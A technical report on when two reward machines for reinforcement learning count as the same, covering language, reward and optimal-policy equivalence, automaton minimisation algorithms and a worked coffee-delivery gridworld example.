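# When Are Two Reward Machines the Same? Language, Reward and Optimal-Policy Equivalence

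## Reward machines, the environments they run in, and one worked example

A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads a stream of events and outputs a number at each one. In reinforcement learning, where an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, that number is the reward the agent tries to collect. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues first proposed reward machines in 2018 and gave them their now usual form in *Reward Machines* (2020).

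Reward machines are meant for tasks whose steps must happen in a certain order. An ordinary reward function depends only on the current step, so it can't express "bring coffee to the office", where the agent should get a reward for entering the office only if it picked up coffee earlier. A reward machine is an automaton that records the relevant history. It has a few nodes, events move it from one node to another, and the reward depends on both the current node and the event.

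People write reward machines by hand, translate them from logical formulas, or infer them from data with an algorithm, so one task can easily end up with several different graphs. Whether these graphs count as the same machine depends on what they have to share. Two machines can accept the same event sequences, give the same rewards, or make the same behaviour optimal, and they can match in one of these ways but not another. To see where these relations differ, we need fixed terms and an example small enough to compute by hand.

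### Labels and labelled environments

A *labelled environment* is a Markov decision process without rewards, plus a labelling function L that names events. The process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, m) that action m takes the agent from state s to state s′, and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The reward machine will supply the rewards.

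The labelling function gives each step a *label*, ℓ = L(s, m, s′), the high-level event that the step produces. Most papers define a label as the set of propositions that hold after the step. The office gridworld of Toro Icarte and colleagues has eight propositions (coffee, mail, office, decoration and four marked locations), so there are 256 conceivable labels. The empty set is the label for a step on which nothing of note happens. A reward machine takes only labels as input, so two steps with the same label have the same effect on it even if their states differ.

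Papers differ on whether the start position gets a label, which changes the length of every label sequence by one. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) labels the start position. In its coffee task, the agent begins at cell (4,6), steps left to the coffee machine, steps back to (4,6), and walks down twice to the office. These four moves yield five labels: nothing, coffee, nothing, nothing, office. This report labels only steps, so the same four moves yield four labels.

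The environment for everything that follows has five places: a start S, a coffee machine C, two corridor cells D and E, and an office O.

| From | Possible moves, with their labels |
|---|---|
| S | to C (a), to D (n) |
| C | to O (b) |
| D | to S (n), to E (n) |
| E | to D (n), to O (b) if the door is open |
| O | none, the episode ends |

Entering C gives the label a, entering O gives b, and every other step gives n, for "nothing". The agent starts at S, the discount is 0.9, and moves always succeed unless a later section adds a slip. A door stands between E and O. When the door is open, the agent can reach the office past the coffee machine or through the corridor. Closing the door removes the move from E to O, so the agent can reach the office only through C.

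### The machine and its numbers

Automata theory calls a machine that outputs a symbol on each transition a Mealy machine. As Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, define it, a reward machine is a Mealy machine whose inputs are labels and whose outputs are real numbers. It has

- a finite set of nodes U, with a start node u₀,
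- a transition function δ, where δ(u, ℓ) is the node that follows u when the machine reads ℓ,
- an output function ρ, where ρ(u, ℓ) is the reward that the machine pays on that reading.

Both functions are defined for every pair of node and label, so the machine has exactly one run on any sequence of labels. We write δ(u₀, h) for the node the machine reaches after reading a label sequence h from u₀. If h is empty, this node is u₀.

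The number of nodes a machine needs depends on where its definition attaches the reward. For example, a machine that gives a reward of 1 for every a and 0 for everything else needs only one node in Mealy form. A Moore machine, which attaches the reward to the node it arrives in, needs two, one for "just read a" and one for the rest. Parac and colleagues attach the reward to the pair of old node and new node. One node isn't enough in that form either, because it has only one such pair and hence one reward for all labels. All three forms can express the same rewards, but a claim that a machine is the smallest possible means little until one knows the form. This report uses Mealy form throughout.

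A reward machine also differs from a plain *task automaton*, which reads the same labels but only accepts or rejects sequences of them. The usual version, as in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), has a set F of accepting nodes in place of the output function, and its language is the set of sequences h for which δ(u₀, h) lies in F. It doesn't specify how much reward a sequence earns or when the reward is given.

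Turning an automaton into a reward machine requires choosing rewards, and researchers choose different ones. Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use automata with accepting final nodes, rejecting final nodes and undecided nodes. They give a reward of 1 for reaching acceptance, −1 for reaching rejection and 0 otherwise. Alechina and Logan, in *Lecture 2*, also suggest 1 for acceptance, but minus infinity for rejection. The difference matters when actions can fail. If rejection has a reward of −1, an agent may accept a small risk of it for a good chance of success, but a reward of minus infinity rules out any plan that might end in rejection. The same automaton can therefore produce two reward machines with different optimal policies.

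### Three machines

The *coffee-then-office machine* gives a reward of 1 on the first b that comes after an a. The *office-only machine* gives a reward of 1 on the first b, whether or not an a came before it. The *coffee-only machine* gives a reward of 1 for each a, and b has no effect. Each cell in the table shows the next node followed by the reward.

| Machine | Node | On a | On b | On n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
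| Coffee-then-office | u₀ (start) | u₁, 0 | u₀, 0 | u₀, 0 |
| | u₁ | u₁, 0 | u₂, 1 | u₁, 0 |
| | u₂ | u₂, 0 | u₂, 0 | u₂, 0 |
| Office-only | v₀ (start) | v₀, 0 | v₁, 1 | v₀, 0 |
| | v₁ | v₁, 0 | v₁, 0 | v₁, 0 |
| Coffee-only | w₀ (start) | w₀, 1 | w₀, 0 | w₀, 0 |

u₀ means "no coffee yet", u₁ means "coffee in hand" and u₂ means "delivered". A b in u₀ changes nothing, so an agent that reaches the office without coffee could in principle go back for it. The nodes u₂ and v₁ are sinks, which prevents a second reward. The coffee-then-office and office-only machines are both structured like a task automaton, with a reward on entry to the final node. The coffee-only machine never finishes, and on the sequence a, n, a it gives rewards 1, 0, 1.

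The *return* of a run adds up its rewards and discounts later ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor is 0.9, so the first step's reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by 0.9, and the third by 0.81. All rewards after the episode ends are zero. The first comparison uses two trajectories, the one past the coffee machine and the one through the corridor with the door open.

| Trajectory | Labels | Coffee-then-office | Office-only | Coffee-only |
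|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, C, O | a, b | 0 + 0.9 · 1 = 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 · 1 = 0.9 | 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 1 |
| S, D, E, O | n, n, b | 0 | 0.81 · 1 = 0.81 | 0 |

### The product, and what "optimal" means in it

A *policy* assigns a probability to each action in each situation, and an *optimal* policy maximises the expected return. Finding an optimal policy is routine when the reward depends only on the current step. With a reward machine, the reward may also depend on earlier events, which the environment state may not record.

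The standard repair is to put the node into the state. The *product* of an environment and a machine is a decision process whose states are pairs (s, u). If the agent takes action m in (s, u) and lands in s′, then with ℓ = L(s, m, s′) the rules are

P′((s′, u′) | (s, u), m) = P(s′ | s, m) if u′ = δ(u, ℓ), and 0 otherwise

r((s, u), m, (s′, u′)) = ρ(u, ℓ)

In the product, the environment's transitions are unchanged, the machine updates its state at each step, and the reward depends only on the current step. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the environment with the machine running beside it. Any reinforcement-learning algorithm for ordinary decision processes therefore applies without change.

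The product with the coffee-then-office machine has 5 × 3 = 15 pairs. A run from the start can reach only six of them, even with the door open: (S, u₀), (D, u₀), (E, u₀), (C, u₁), (O, u₂), and (O, u₀) for an agent that arrives without coffee.

Let v(s, u) be the best expected return from a pair onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

v(s, u) = max over m of the expected value of ρ(u, ℓ) + γ · v(s′, u′),

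with v = 0 at O. The values follow backwards from the office. At (C, u₁) the single move pays 1, so v = 1. At (S, u₀) the move to C pays nothing now and leads to a pair worth 1, which makes 0.9. At (D, u₀) going back to S is worth 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81. At (E, u₀) the open door leads to an office that pays nothing, while turning round is worth 0.9 · 0.81 = 0.729. An optimal agent that finds itself in the corridor without coffee turns back, even with the office next door.

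On this small map, the step from C to O is rewarded and the step from E to O is not, so the two ends of a step determine this machine's reward. A reward function over steps could therefore replace all three nodes, but a function of labels could not, because both steps produce b. Toro Icarte and colleagues also allow a more general machine in which each node outputs a reward function over steps instead of a number. In that form, one node suffices for every reward that depends only on the current step. The machines in this report assign rewards by label, so the example keeps its three nodes.

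### Comparing policies across machines

The optimal policies for the coffee-then-office and office-only products can't be compared directly because they have different domains. The coffee-then-office policy is a function on 15 pairs and the office-only policy is a function on 10, and the pair (D, u₀) does not exist in the second product. Matching nodes by name does not help, since the names are arbitrary and the machines have different numbers of nodes.

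Both policies do, however, determine what the agent does after any given history. The label history h fixes the node, so one can substitute it:

π(m | s, h) = π_product(m | s, δ(u₀, h))

The left-hand side contains no nodes. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, call this function a prefix tree policy and use it because an outside observer sees the agent's states and labels but not the machine's nodes. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), by the same researchers, drops the assumption that the observer knows the labels and lets the policy depend on the history of states instead. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011), which predates reward machines, already treats a policy as a map from state histories to actions. An optimal policy of the product translates into an optimal policy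 over histories, as *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) states for a closely related construction.

The function needs both the state and the label history. The history alone is not enough because, after the labels n, n, the agent may be at E, or it may have gone to D and returned to S, and the available moves differ between E and S. The state alone is not enough in general either. In the office run of Parac and colleagues, the agent visits cell (4,6) twice and moves left the first time, before it has coffee, and down the second time. Only pairs (s, h) that can occur matter when comparing policies, so what an agent would do at C after a history without an a is irrelevant.

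### Renaming

One difference between machines never matters, under any relation in this subject. Call the nodes of the coffee-then-office machine "empty-handed", "carrying" and "done" in place of u₀, u₁ and u₂, and nothing about the task has changed. In general a *renaming* from one machine to another is a one-to-one matching I between their full sets of nodes that sends start node to start node and satisfies, for every node u and label ℓ,

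δ′(I(u), ℓ) = I(δ(u, ℓ)) and ρ′(I(u), ℓ) = ρ(u, ℓ).

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) imposes only the condition on transitions and treats the outputs separately, so that it can compare graphs whose rewards still need correcting. Suppose both conditions hold. The two machines start in matching nodes, and whenever they read the same label from matching nodes, they output the same reward and move to matching nodes again. They therefore give the same rewards on every sequence, their products are copies of each other, and their optimal policies coincide as functions of state and history.

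Renaming applies only to nodes. Swapping the labels a and b in the coffee-then-office reward machine changes the task, because the resulting machine gives reward for visiting the office first and then the coffee machine.

Renaming nodes still creates duplicate candidates for a program that searches for machines. With the start node fixed as number 1, a machine with ten nodes that all behave differently has 9! = 362,880 numberings, and a naive search treats each as a separate candidate. In the 2026 work by Shehab and colleagues, the program must also infer the labelling, so the arbitrary names of the labels create further duplicates. They fix the label of the first state in advance, which removes some of the permuted copies.

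Two machines can behave identically even if they have different numbers of nodes. *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (2019) describes a Mealy machine with seven states, two of which behave identically. A learner that sees only inputs and outputs can tell six apart, and the machine it builds always produces the right output but is not a renaming of the original. The coffee-then-office, office-only and coffee-only machines have three, two and one nodes respectively, so no two of them are renamings of each other. Yet two of them give the same return for the trip past the coffee machine, and a different pair give the same return for the trip through the corridor. In what sense, if any, are two of these machines the same?

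## Accepting the same traces: language equivalence and Myhill–Nerode minimisation

The oldest way to compare automata is by what they accept, ignoring rewards. Two task automata A and B are *language-equivalent* if their languages L(A) and L(B), the sets of label sequences they accept, are equal. This condition covers every finite label sequence, including the empty sequence and sequences such as a, a that no agent can produce on the five-place map.

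The three example machines need accepting nodes before the definition applies to them. The natural choices are u₂ for the coffee-then-office machine and v₁ for the office-only machine. The office-only machine then accepts the one-label sequence b, which takes it to v₁, while the coffee-then-office machine stays in u₀ and rejects it. The coffee-only machine has a single node, so it accepts either every sequence or none. It differs from the other two whether or not that node is accepting, so no two of the three machines are language-equivalent.

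That quickly settles the comparison of the three machines, but the theory behind language equivalence matters for all the finer relations too. Every language accepted by a deterministic automaton on finite sequences has a unique smallest such automaton, which fast algorithms can find.

### Prefixes with the same future

Suppose an automaton has read a prefix x. What does it still need to know about x? Only what affects later verdicts. Two prefixes x and y are *Myhill–Nerode equivalent* for a language L if every continuation has the same verdict after both:

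x ≡ y if, for every sequence w, xw is in L exactly when yw is in L.

The continuation w may be empty, so equivalent prefixes also have the same verdict themselves.

The coffee-then-office automaton accepts the language "an a, later a b". The language's prefixes fall into three classes, and two continuations are enough to distinguish the classes.

| Prefixes | Examples | Verdict now | Verdict after a further b |
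|---|---|---|---|
| No a yet | empty; b; n, n | reject | reject |
| An a, but no b since | a; b, a, n | reject | accept |
| An a, later a b | a, b; a, n, b, a | accept | accept |

The prefixes "empty" and "b" are in the same equivalence class because any continuation is accepted after both or after neither. This holds even though the agent has not visited the office in the first case and has visited it to no effect in the second.

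The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957, states that some finite automaton accepts L exactly when this relation has finitely many classes, and that the smallest such automaton then has one node per class.

The first half shows that no automaton for L can have fewer nodes than there are classes. If x and y lead an automaton for L to the same node, then xw and yw also lead to the same node for any continuation w. The automaton therefore accepts both or rejects both, so x ≡ y. It follows that prefixes from different classes must lead to different nodes.

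The second half builds an automaton with exactly that many nodes, one for each class, where [x] denotes the class of x. The start node is the class of the empty sequence, reading ℓ in [x] leads to [xℓ], and [x] accepts if x is in L. The transition doesn't depend on which member of the class we pick. If x ≡ y, then xℓ ≡ yℓ, because continuing xℓ and yℓ with w is the same as continuing x and y with ℓw. After reading h the automaton is in [h], so it accepts h exactly when h is in L.

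Uniqueness follows from the same count. Let B be any other automaton for L with as many nodes as there are classes. Each class has its own node in B, so the equal counts make nodes and classes match one to one. This matching sends start to start and preserves transitions, because if x leads to node q, then xℓ leads to δ(q, ℓ), which is the node matched to [xℓ]. So B is the class automaton with its nodes renamed, with accepting nodes in place of rewards.

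The theorem also shows which tasks no finite automaton can recognise. One example is the task of accepting exactly the sequences with equally many a's and b's. After three a's, the continuation b, b, b makes the counts equal, but after any other number of a's it does not. The same argument applies to every number of a's, so each number belongs to a different equivalence class, and the automaton would need infinitely many nodes.

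### Shrinking an automaton round by round

In practice, one starts from an automaton rather than a list of prefixes. Berstel, Boasson and colleagues (2010), in *Minimization of automata*, restate the relation for nodes, calling p and q equivalent if the automaton accepts the same continuations from both. To obtain the minimal automaton, one first deletes every node unreachable from the start, then merges equivalent nodes. The difficult step is finding which nodes are equivalent, since there are infinitely many continuations to compare.

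The following automaton also accepts "an a, later a b", but it has five nodes and records whether a b came too early.

| Node | What has happened | On a | On b | On n | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ (start) | neither a nor b | p₂ | p₁ | p₀ | no |
| p₁ | a b, no a | p₃ | p₁ | p₁ | no |
| p₂ | an a, no b | p₂ | p₄ | p₂ | no |
| p₃ | a b, then an a | p₃ | p₄ | p₃ | no |
| p₄ | an a, later a b | p₄ | p₄ | p₄ | yes |

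Moore's algorithm starts with a coarse partition of the nodes and refines it. Two nodes are h-equivalent if no continuation of length at most h separates them. Nodes p and q are (h+1)-equivalent exactly when they are h-equivalent and, for every label ℓ, δ(p, ℓ) and δ(q, ℓ) are h-equivalent. The algorithm can therefore compute each partition from the previous one by looking one step ahead.

- Round 0 compares verdicts only. The classes are {p₀, p₁, p₂, p₃} and {p₄}.
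- Round 1 looks one label ahead. On b, the nodes p₂ and p₃ move to p₄, while p₀ and p₁ move to p₁. The large class splits, which leaves {p₀, p₁}, {p₂, p₃} and {p₄}.
- Round 2 finds nothing more to split. On a, both p₀ and p₁ move into {p₂, p₃}, and on b or n both stay in {p₀, p₁}. The nodes p₂ and p₃ also move to the same classes as each other on every label.

The algorithm stops once a round changes nothing, because no later round can change anything either. Merging each class into one node gives the coffee-then-office graph, which no longer records the early b. Its nodes are u₀ = {p₀, p₁}, u₁ = {p₂, p₃} and u₂ = {p₄}.

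With n nodes and k labels, each round takes time proportional to kn. Berstel and colleagues give a worst case of n − 2 refinements, so the total time is proportional to kn². One example is an automaton that accepts once it has counted n − 1 a's. Each round separates only one node, first the node that is one a short of acceptance, then the node that is two short, and so on. Such automata are rare, and Berstel and colleagues report a result by David that the average running time over all complete automata with n nodes grows only as n log log n.

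Hopcroft's algorithm reduces the worst case to kn log n. It keeps a list of *splitters*, each a pair of a class W and a label ℓ. For each pair, it splits every class in which some nodes move into W on ℓ and others do not. On the five-node automaton, it starts from the same two classes as Moore's and puts the smaller one, {p₄}, on the list with each of the three labels. The pair ({p₄}, b) separates p₂ and p₃ from p₀ and p₁. The two halves are the same size, so the algorithm can add either one, say {p₂, p₃}, to the list with each label. None of the five pairs left on the list splits a class, so the algorithm ends with the same three classes after processing six pairs.

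Suppose the algorithm has already split everything by a class P, so that on ℓ each class moves either wholly into P or wholly outside it. If P later breaks into P₁ and P₂, the algorithm needs to add only one of them to the list. Any node that moves into P but not into P₁ must move into P₂, so splitting by P₁ also splits by P₂. The algorithm always adds the smaller half, so each time a node returns to the list for a given label, its class is at most half as large as before. This can happen only about log₂ n times.

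*Efficient Minimization of DFAs with Partial Transition Functions* (2008) recounts that Hopcroft's 1970 analysis treated the number of labels, k, as a constant and that Gries made the factor k explicit. This factor matters for reward machines because the office gridworld has 256 conceivable labels. Hopcroft's algorithm has the better worst case, but Moore's appeared to be faster on average in the experiments of *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (2009).

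Brzozowski's method instead reverses all arrows of the automaton, swaps start and accepting nodes, makes the result deterministic and drops unreachable nodes. Repeating these steps once gives the minimal automaton. Berstel and colleagues describe the method as simple and often quick, but the intermediate automaton can be exponentially large.

### Testing two automata against each other

One can test two automata for equivalence by minimising both and checking whether the results are the same up to renaming of nodes, but a joint search is more direct. *Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages* (Almeida, Moreira and Reis, 2009) gives a simple version. The search starts from the pair of start nodes, follows each label in both automata at once, and collects every pair of nodes it reaches. The automata are language-equivalent exactly when no collected pair combines an accepting node with a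 rejecting one. If the automata have m and n nodes, there are at most mn pairs, so the search ends.

For the five-node automaton and the coffee-then-office automaton, the search starts at (p₀, u₀), where the label a leads to (p₂, u₁) and b leads to (p₁, u₀). From (p₁, u₀), a leads to (p₃, u₁). From both (p₂, u₁) and (p₃, u₁), b leads to (p₄, u₂). All other moves lead to pairs already found. The search reaches five of the fifteen possible pairs, and in each pair both states accept or both reject, so the automata are equivalent.

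When the second automaton is the office-only one, the search finds a disagreement after one step. Reading b from (u₀, v₀) leads to (u₀, v₁), where only v₁ accepts. The labels on the path to such a pair form a sequence on which the automata disagree, and breadth-first search finds a shortest one.

An older algorithm by Hopcroft and Karp avoids checking most of the pairs. If p must agree with q and q must agree with r, then p must agree with r, so the algorithm doesn't need to check p and r separately. It puts nodes that must agree into one set, and when the same label leads from two such nodes to nodes in different sets, it merges those sets. Every merge reduces the number of sets by one, so there are at most m + n − 1 merges. For two automata with a thousand nodes each, that is at most 1,999 merges, while the simple search may have to check a million pairs. The running time is very nearly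 proportional to k(m + n). Almeida and colleagues add a check that stops the search at the first pair with different verdicts, which helps because two randomly drawn automata are rarely equivalent.

*Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking* (2025) describes the relation that the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm builds as a *bisimulation*. Matched nodes have the same verdict, and on every label they move to matched nodes. A renaming is a bisimulation that matches nodes one to one. In the five-node example, two nodes match u₀ and two match u₁.

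### How long a distinguishing sequence must be

If two automata with m and n states differ, some sequence of at most mn − 1 labels shows the difference, because the joint search visits at most mn pairs of states and a shortest path to a bad pair repeats none of them. Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues (2011) note in *Remarks on Separating Words* that the minimisation algorithm gives a much better bound, m + n − 2, and that no smaller bound holds in general.

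We can treat the two automata as one automaton with m + n nodes and run Moore's rounds on it. If the languages differ, some nodes accept and others do not, so round 0 has two classes. Each later round adds at least one class until the partition stops changing, and there are at most m + n classes, so the partition is final after at most m + n − 2 rounds. Two nodes are in different classes after round h exactly when some sequence of length at most h distinguishes them. So if the languages differ, the two start nodes are in different classes by round m + n − 2, and a sequence of at most that length distinguishes them.

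The bound requires complete automata, in which every node has a move for every label. An automaton with missing moves first needs a rejecting sink, which counts as a node.

A pair of automata over a single label reaches the bound. One is a cycle of two nodes that accepts sequences of even length, and the other is a cycle of three nodes that accepts sequences whose length leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 3. Both accept lengths 0 and 2 and reject length 1, so they first differ at length 3, which is 2 + 3 − 2.

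One can therefore decide language equivalence by testing every sequence up to the length bound, but this is inefficient. For automata with five and three nodes over three labels, there are 1,093 sequences of length 6 or less, whereas the joint search examines only five pairs. The bound is more useful in proofs. Bordais and Neider (2025), in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*, use it to compare two numbers instead of two infinite languages. If two automata have at most n nodes each and one language strictly contains the other, then the automaton with the larger language accepts strictly more sequences of length up to 2n − 2. Bordais and Neider also show how to compute these counts step by step, without listing the sequences.

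### Infinite traces

Some tasks never end, such as "once you have fetched coffee, keep fetching it". A *deterministic Büchi automaton* handles such tasks by reading an infinite sequence and accepting it if the run passes through accepting nodes infinitely often. These automata may need more nodes than there are classes. *Transition-based vs stated-based acceptance for automata over infinite words* (Casares, 2025) gives the example of the infinite sequences over a and b that contain either no a or infinitely many. The prefixes fall into two classes, those without an a and those with at least one, but an automaton with accepting nodes needs at least three nodes. Here are two three-node automata for this language, which differ only in where the first a leads.

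| Node | On a, first automaton | On a, second automaton | On b | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (start) | y | z | x | yes |
| y | y | y | z | yes |
| z | y | y | z | no |

Both accept the language, because in either one a run that reads infinitely many a's keeps returning to y, and a run that reads a last a eventually stays at z. Both are as small as possible, and neither is a renaming of the other. The nodes y and z accept the same infinite continuations, but they can't be merged, because the merged node would accept either too much or too little. *Minimization and Canonization of GFG Transition-Based Automata* (Abu Radi and Kupferman, 2021) records that finding a smallest deterministic Büchi automaton is NP-complete, so no fast general method is likely to exist. Using accepting transitions instead of accepting nodes would shrink this example to two nodes, but *Characterizing the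 Polynomial-Time Minimizable ω-Automata* (2025) proves that the problem is still NP-complete. Merging works for *weak* automata, where the nodes on any common cycle are either all accepting or all rejecting. The coffee-then-office automaton is weak, since its only cycles are loops at single nodes.

Nondeterministic automata, which may have several moves for the same label, raise a more serious problem, because two of them can accept the same language and still give an agent different chances of success. Such an automaton accepts a sequence if at least one of its possible runs succeeds. In the product with a decision process, however, the agent has to choose the automaton's moves without seeing future labels. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) compares the highest probability with which any policy can produce a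 label sequence in the language with the highest probability with which any policy can produce an accepting run in the product. An automaton is *good for MDPs* if the two are equal for every finite Markov decision process. The paper's counterexample accepts every infinite sequence of a's and b's, but each label must be guessed in advance by choosing between a move that fits only a and a move that fits only b. If a fair coin produces the labels, the first k guesses are all correct with probability (1/2)ᵏ, so the run succeeds with probability 0. A deterministic automaton with one accepting node has the same language and succeeds with probability 1. Deterministic automata, including reward machines as defined here, are always good for MDPs because they leave the agent no automaton moves to choose.

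### When, how often and how much

We attach rewards to the coffee-then-office graph, with u₂ as its accepting node, in four ways. The table shows the rewards each version gives on the trace a, b, n, b, and the return at a discount factor of 0.9, in an environment where the agent can continue after reaching the office.

| Payment rule | Rewards on a, b, n, b | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on entering u₂ | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.9 |
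| 1 on every step that ends in u₂ | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 2.439 |
| 0.5 on entering u₁, 0.5 on entering u₂ | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.95 |
| 10 on entering u₂ | 0, 10, 0, 0 | 9 |

The underlying task automaton is the same each time, so language equivalence can't tell these four machines apart.

We can recover part of what is missing by using the language of sequences whose *last label* earns a reward, instead of the sequences that complete the task. For the original coffee-then-office machine, these are the sequences that end in the first b after an a. An automaton with accepting nodes needs four nodes for this language, because it must accept a sequence that has just been rewarded and reject one that was rewarded earlier. Casares shows that if the last transition determines acceptance instead, every language of finite sequences that a finite automaton can accept still has a unique smallest automaton. It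 has one node per class of a slightly coarser relation, in which two prefixes are equivalent if every *non-empty* continuation is either accepted after both or rejected after both. This automaton is never larger than the smallest one with accepting nodes and can be half its size.

| Sequences that end in a reward for | Smallest with accepting nodes | Smallest with accepting transitions |
|---|---|---|
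| Coffee-then-office | 4 | 3 |
| Office-only | 3 | 2 |
| Coffee-only | 2 | 1 |

The last column matches the node counts of the three reward machines, which also put their output on transitions. If a machine's rewards are only 0 or 1, this language determines when and how often it gives a reward of 1, because we can check whether each prefix is in the language. The language alone does not determine the size of a reward.

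Reward amounts matter as soon as a task has more than one rewarded step. In *Online Learning of non-Markovian Reward Models*, Rens, Raskin and colleagues use a treasure hunt in which the agent finds a map, then either hires a guide or buys equipment, collects the treasure and sells it to a jeweller. The guide route gives rewards of 10, 70, 95 and 180, and the equipment route gives 10, 80, 80 and 180. Both routes finish the task and give a reward at each of the four steps, so neither language distinguishes them. Without discounting, the guide route totals 355 and the equipment route 350, so an equivalence has to compare reward amounts to preserve the difference.

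## Paying the same rewards on every label sequence

The most direct way to compare reward amounts is to compare full reward sequences. Write A(h) for the sequence of rewards that machine A gives while reading the label sequence h. Two reward machines A and B are *reward-equivalent* if A(h) = B(h) for every finite label sequence h. As with language equivalence, this includes sequences that no environment produces. *State Matching and Multiple References in Adaptive Active Automata Learning* (2024) instead calls the start nodes of two such machines "language equivalent", although their outputs have to match and not just their accept-or-reject verdicts.

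No two of the three example machines are reward-equivalent. On the single label a, the coffee-only machine gives 1 and the other two give 0. On the single label b, the office-only machine gives 1 and the coffee-then-office machine gives 0.

A closer comparison needs a fourth machine, the *repeat-delivery machine*, which gives a reward of 1 on every b that has an a somewhere before it, not only on the first such b.

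| Node | On a | On b | On n |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₀ (start) | d₁, 0 | d₀, 0 | d₀, 0 |
| d₁ | d₁, 0 | d₁, 1 | d₁, 0 |

The coffee-then-office machine and the repeat-delivery machine give at least one reward on the same set of label sequences, those with an a and later a b. But on a, b, b the first gives 0, 1, 0 and the second gives 0, 1, 1. If the agent can leave the office and come back, it can earn more reward by doing so repeatedly under the repeat-delivery machine, but not under the coffee-then-office machine.

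### The smallest machine for a reward function

Myhill and Nerode's prefix relation carries over with one change. Two prefixes x and y are now equivalent if, for every continuation w, the machine gives the same rewards while reading w after x as after y. Rewards earned during x and y don't count. The table applies this to three prefixes and two continuations.

| Prefix | Coffee-then-office: rewards on b | on a, b | Repeat-delivery: rewards on b | on a, b |
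|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| a | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| a, b | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 |

The three prefixes have different futures in the coffee-then-office machine, so it needs three nodes. In the repeat-delivery machine, the prefixes "a" and "a, b" have the same future, so two nodes are enough. The smallest automaton for the language "an a, later a b" has three nodes because it must record whether a delivery has happened. The repeat-delivery machine is smaller because it does not need to record this.

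The smallest machine again has one node per class. Reading ℓ in the class of x gives the reward for ℓ after x and leads to the class of xℓ. The counting argument from the last section shows that any other machine of that size is a renaming of this one. *Well-Pointed Coalgebras* (2013) proves uniqueness for every *causal* function from input to output sequences, meaning one where each output depends only on the inputs so far. It credits Samuel Eilenberg with the condition for finiteness, which is that the prefixes leave only finitely many different functions for the rest of the input. A task that gives a reward of 1 for the first a, 2 for the second, and so on fails this condition. After k a's, the next one gives a reward of k + 1, so each k needs its own node.

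Partition refinement shrinks a given machine as before, except for its first split. The method for task automata starts by separating accepting from rejecting nodes. In *On the Finiteness Problem for Automaton (Semi)groups*, Akhavi, Klimann and colleagues (2011) instead start by grouping nodes that give the same output on each individual input. They also prove that the merged machine computes the same function as the original.

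If the five-node automaton of the last section gives a reward of 1 on entering p₄, only p₂ and p₃ can earn a reward on the next label. The first partition is therefore {p₀, p₁, p₄} and {p₂, p₃}, which groups the "finished" node p₄ with the two "no coffee yet" nodes. In the next round, p₄ splits off because the label a takes p₀ and p₁ into {p₂, p₃} but leaves p₄ where it is. Nothing splits after that. The result is the same coffee-then-office machine that we got by starting from acceptance, though the splits along the way are different.

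*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) works through a similar case, a seven-node detector for the inputs 010 and 110. The first split separates the nodes for 01 and 11 from the rest, since they are the only ones from which the next input can produce a detection. The final machine has four nodes. The nodes for "read 0" and "read 1" merge because the target sequences differ only in their first symbol.

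The bound on the length of the shortest distinguishing sequence also rises by one, from m + n − 2 for task automata with m and n nodes to m + n − 1 for reward machines. This is because the empty sequence produces no reward and so can't distinguish anything. The earlier proof still works, except that the count of classes now starts with sequences of length 1.

A pair of machines over one label reaches this bound. One is a cycle of two nodes that repeats the rewards 0, 1, and the other is a cycle of three nodes that repeats 0, 1, 0. Their rewards first differ at step 4, which is 2 + 3 − 1.

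Moore's method finds a shortest sequence that separates each pair of nodes in one machine in time proportional to tn, where t is the number of transitions and n is the number of nodes. *Minimal separating sequences for all pairs of states* reduces this to t log n by building on Hopcroft's algorithm.

We can also turn this question back into one about acceptance. Xu and colleagues build a task automaton that reads pairs of a label and a reward. It follows the reward machine as long as each reward matches the machine's, and otherwise moves to a rejecting sink. For the coffee-then-office machine, the automaton accepts (a, 0), (b, 1) and rejects (a, 0), (b, 0). Two reward machines are reward-equivalent exactly when their task automata accept the same language, so every test from the last section applies, with one extra node per machine.

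### From acceptance to reward

People often start from a task automaton and add rewards afterwards. Language equivalence then guarantees reward equivalence if the rule for adding rewards computes each one only from the verdicts on the prefixes read so far. Two automata with the same language give the same verdict on every prefix, so such a rule gives them the same rewards. This argument fails if the rule depends on the automaton's nodes or edges.

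Two rules of the safe kind are common. The *acceptance rule* gives 1 on every step after which the automaton accepts the sequence so far. *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces* (2016) describes a task automaton as a Moore machine with output 1 in accepting nodes and 0 elsewhere, and the acceptance rule uses those outputs as rewards. The *completion rule* gives 1 only when the automaton goes from rejecting to accepting. The coffee-then-office machine applies the completion rule to "an a, later a b". On the same language, the acceptance rule would keep giving 1 on every step after the delivery.

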